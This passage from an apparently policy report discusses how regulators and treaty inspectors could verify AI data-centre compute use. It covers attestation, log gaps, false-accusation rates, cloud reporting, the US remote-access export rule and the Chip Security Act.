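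That estimate might come to 30% of the data centre's peak capacity. A hidden job using the other 70% could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 17 days, but this doesn't justify accusing the company of running one, because an honest service could easily have the same gap. People ask fewer questions at night, and a GPU that generates text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. To investigate further, the enforcer could ask for hourly traffic figures and compare the company's efficiency with that of similar services.

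Wrong results are more serious. A single GPU that occasionally fails the check probably has a fault. If hundreds fail in the same way, the company is probably not running the model it declared. After repeating the check and hearing the company's answer, the enforcer could justly penalise the company for a false declaration. This evidence wouldn't justify a penalty for secret training, because the company might have switched to a compressed version of the model to save money.

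The log may also have gaps. If the rules require the company to report, the enforcer can fine it for unexplained gaps without proving what happened during them. These fines should be small, because crashes also cause gaps.

### With a trusted host

The host's log lists every program and input that the host sent to the GPUs. If it shows a program on 40 GPUs that calculates gradients and repeatedly changes a model's weights, the enforcer has direct evidence of training and should immediately order the company to keep the original data behind the logged hashes.

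There may still be an innocent explanation. An engineer may have run a benchmark, or the company may have fine-tuned the approved model under a permission missing from the enforcer's records. An examiner can re-run part of the job from the stored inputs to find out which model it trained and on what data. If the result contradicts the company's explanation, a penalty is justified.

If the log contains no training, the company's software probably didn't request any. If the enforcer has also blocked the other routes to the GPUs, it could close the case, apart from occasional spot checks. Hidden work could then remain only if the GPUs themselves were compromised. In that case, the chip's maker or someone in the supply chain might be responsible, and the company that bought the GPUs might be a victim.

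### With confidential GPUs

The enforcer receives signed reports of the software that controls each GPU, the software's own log of jobs, and regular confirmation that each session is still running. A valid report that shows an unapproved training image on a GPU registered for inference would be strong evidence of a violation. The company should still have a chance to show that it loaded the image by mistake and never used it.

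A failed attestation is much weaker evidence. A technician may have installed firmware for which the enforcer has no reference values yet, or a certificate may have expired. The enforcer should ask the company to correct the problem and submit a new report.

When reports stop, the enforcer can at least calculate how much work the gap could hide. If 12 GPUs each stop reporting for six hours, they could do about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations at peak speed, or 2.6% of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²². The enforcer can simply record a gap of that size. Gaps would have to total about 2,800 GPU-hours to hide a run at the monitoring threshold, and about 278,000 GPU-hours to hide one at the treaty's limit.

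The enforcer has to add up all the gaps, because a hidden job can save its progress in one and resume in another. The enforcer would have good reason to ask questions as unexplained gaps approach 2,800 GPU-hours, and should inspect well before they approach 278,000. Number formats that let the GPU work faster would lower both figures.

A complete record clears the company only if the enforcer believes nobody has extracted the chips' keys. Monfared and colleagues suggest that timing puzzles could also help here, because confidential mode doesn't guarantee an account of how much of the GPU a job used.

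### Which claims have support?

The table covers evidence from the machines themselves and leaves out power meters, network taps and auditing computers. "Shown" means someone has demonstrated the method on real hardware, usually on a small scale and without a determined attacker. "Argued" means the claim follows from how the parts should work, but nobody has tested the whole method.

| Claim | Nothing-trusted | Host-enclave | Trusted-host | Confidential-GPU |
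|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Shown, on 24 H200s | Shown, by the same test | Shown, by the same test | Shown, by the vendor's key |
| Work done | Shown for puzzles, unsupported for declared work | Shown, by checking results | Shown, by the enclave's checks | Shown, for jobs on one GPU |
| Amount | Unsupported | Argued, from checked results | Argued, from the command log | Argued, from attested inputs |
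| Content | Unsupported | Shown, for declared jobs | Shown for declared jobs, argued for others in the log | Shown, for attested jobs |
| Exclusivity | Unsupported | Unsupported | Argued, if no other route reaches the GPU | Argued, if the session is unbroken |
| Completeness | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The former employee's tip is about exclusivity, which no experiment has shown in any of the four settings. SAGE comes closest, using a host enclave, but it assumes that the GPU's hardware and firmware can be trusted.

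### The risk of wrongful accusations

One objection to timing tests and other weak signals is that enforcers will use them to accuse honest companies. Suppose an enforcer monitors 100 data centres, five of which are training in secret, with a test that flags 90% of those five and 10% of the honest ones. Monfared and colleagues suggest 10% as the highest rate of wrongful rejection for their proof-of-work test. On average, the enforcer would flag 4.5 of the secret trainers and 9.5 honest data centres. If it treated every flag as proof, about two in three accusations would be false.

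A flag should only trigger an inspection. If inspectors find 80% of the hidden jobs and make a false finding at 1% of honest sites, they would on average confirm 3.6 cheats and wrongly accuse 0.1 honest operators, so about 97% of the accusations would be correct. These figures are invented, but they show how a test far too weak to justify a penalty can still help inspectors choose where to inspect.

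This works only if the inspectors find new evidence, such as saved copies of the second model, its training data, or employees who worked on it. They learn very little from timing the same slow GPUs again and getting the same delay.

Honest operators would still receive two thirds of the inspections. A data centre with unusual cooling might fail the same test every month, so the enforcer should adjust that site's baseline once inspectors have found the cause. A government could also choose a loose threshold as a pretext for searching a company it dislikes. Requiring it to publish the threshold in advance would make this harder. Inspecting some sites at random would also help, because an inspection would no longer imply suspicion.

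The enforcer needs to know the error rates before it can set a sensible threshold. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and argued that regulators need one before they base decisions on this method. Kimpson's tests of GPU current are a first step toward measuring these rates.

### Regulators and cloud providers

A domestic regulator can often get its evidence from a cloud company that rents GPUs to others. Heim and colleagues examined this role for cloud companies in 2024, when a US executive order set reporting requirements for large training runs and computing clusters. According to Ansari, the order covered clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second with fast networking, about 100 times the size of the example data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is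 practical to administer, although nobody had tested its accuracy against people trying to evade it.

Ansari rates cloud companies' existing billing and technical records as usable now. Classifiers trained on such data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. For a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a warning at the halfway point would come after about 139,000 H100-hours at peak speed. A customer could avoid the warning by renting from several providers, so the regulator would have to combine the providers' records.

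A regulator that trusts the cloud company is roughly in the trusted-host setting, with the customer as the prover. If the customer rents a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the cloud company can't read the customer's jobs, so the regulator needs attested records instead. If an AI company owns the data centre, as in the example, the regulator has no independent provider to ask. But a domestic regulator may be able to demand documents, interview staff and send inspectors, so even a weak signal can be useful.

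Current regulation makes little use of these verification methods. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own reports of their compute use, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

### The US rule on remote access

Export controls traditionally apply to the movement of chips, but a company can use a chip in another country over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside its rules. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import.

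A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to certain foreign companies. The rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers later changes in use. Data centres that already provided such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

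The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. If the 1,000 GPUs in the example were H100s and all served Chinese customers, they would exceed it. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them.

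For this trigger, the parties need to know who the customers are, who owns them, and how much computing power they can use, but they don't need to measure what the chips are doing. Morrison Foerster advises companies to review their customer checks, contracts and compliance procedures. Months before the rule, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) similarly described the expectation as "risk-based compliance and due diligence".

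The basic threshold also doesn't depend on whether the customer trains a model or only runs one. But the rule has an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably systems that suggest things like videos or products. A company relying on this exception might have to show what kind of work its GPUs did, and attested job records could help.

Technical evidence might also affect what a company legally "knows". US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A cloud company whose logs contained evidence of a hidden Chinese customer would have trouble claiming ignorance. A slow answer to a timing puzzle wouldn't have the same effect, because it contains no information about who the customer is.

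### Bills on chip location

Ansari points out that export controls rely on someone being able to check where chips go after their sale, but provide no way to do it. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check, but it was not yet law on 9 December 2026. That day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

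The same defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location check over the network or an on-site audit. The bill calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

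The industry's position on location checks is unclear. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the safeguards. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

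The enforcer could use a location check to learn whether the 1,000 GPUs were still in their registered building, but not what they were running. If a GPU stopped responding, the enforcer should ask the owner why before sending inspectors. A penalty for smuggling would need stronger evidence, such as shipping records or the chip itself, found in a forbidden country.

### A treaty between rivals

Rival states may have to start from the setting where nothing is trusted, which has the fewest supported claims in the table. They could move to a better one only by agreeing to trust particular chips. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance and found that those a treaty needs most, such as on-chip metering of operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such metering, which would then take another 4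 years to become widespread. If the work had started in April 2026, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

By then it may be harder to introduce. A few manufacturers now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a treaty could require changes at a small number of factories, but Ansari expects this concentration to decline over roughly the same period.

Until then, a treaty would have to rely mainly on inspections and equipment outside the chips. If 12 of the 1,000 GPUs in the example responded late, the inspecting state would first ask for an explanation through an agreed channel. If the delays continued, it could send inspectors at short notice to look for saved models and training data and check the GPUs against the register.

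A false accusation could do more damage under a treaty than in domestic regulation, because there may be no court that both sides accept, and the accused state could leave the agreement. The states should therefore agree in advance which results justify an inspection and how quickly the host must admit inspectors. A state that refused such an inspection would then breach the treaty, even if it had used its GPUs only as permitted.
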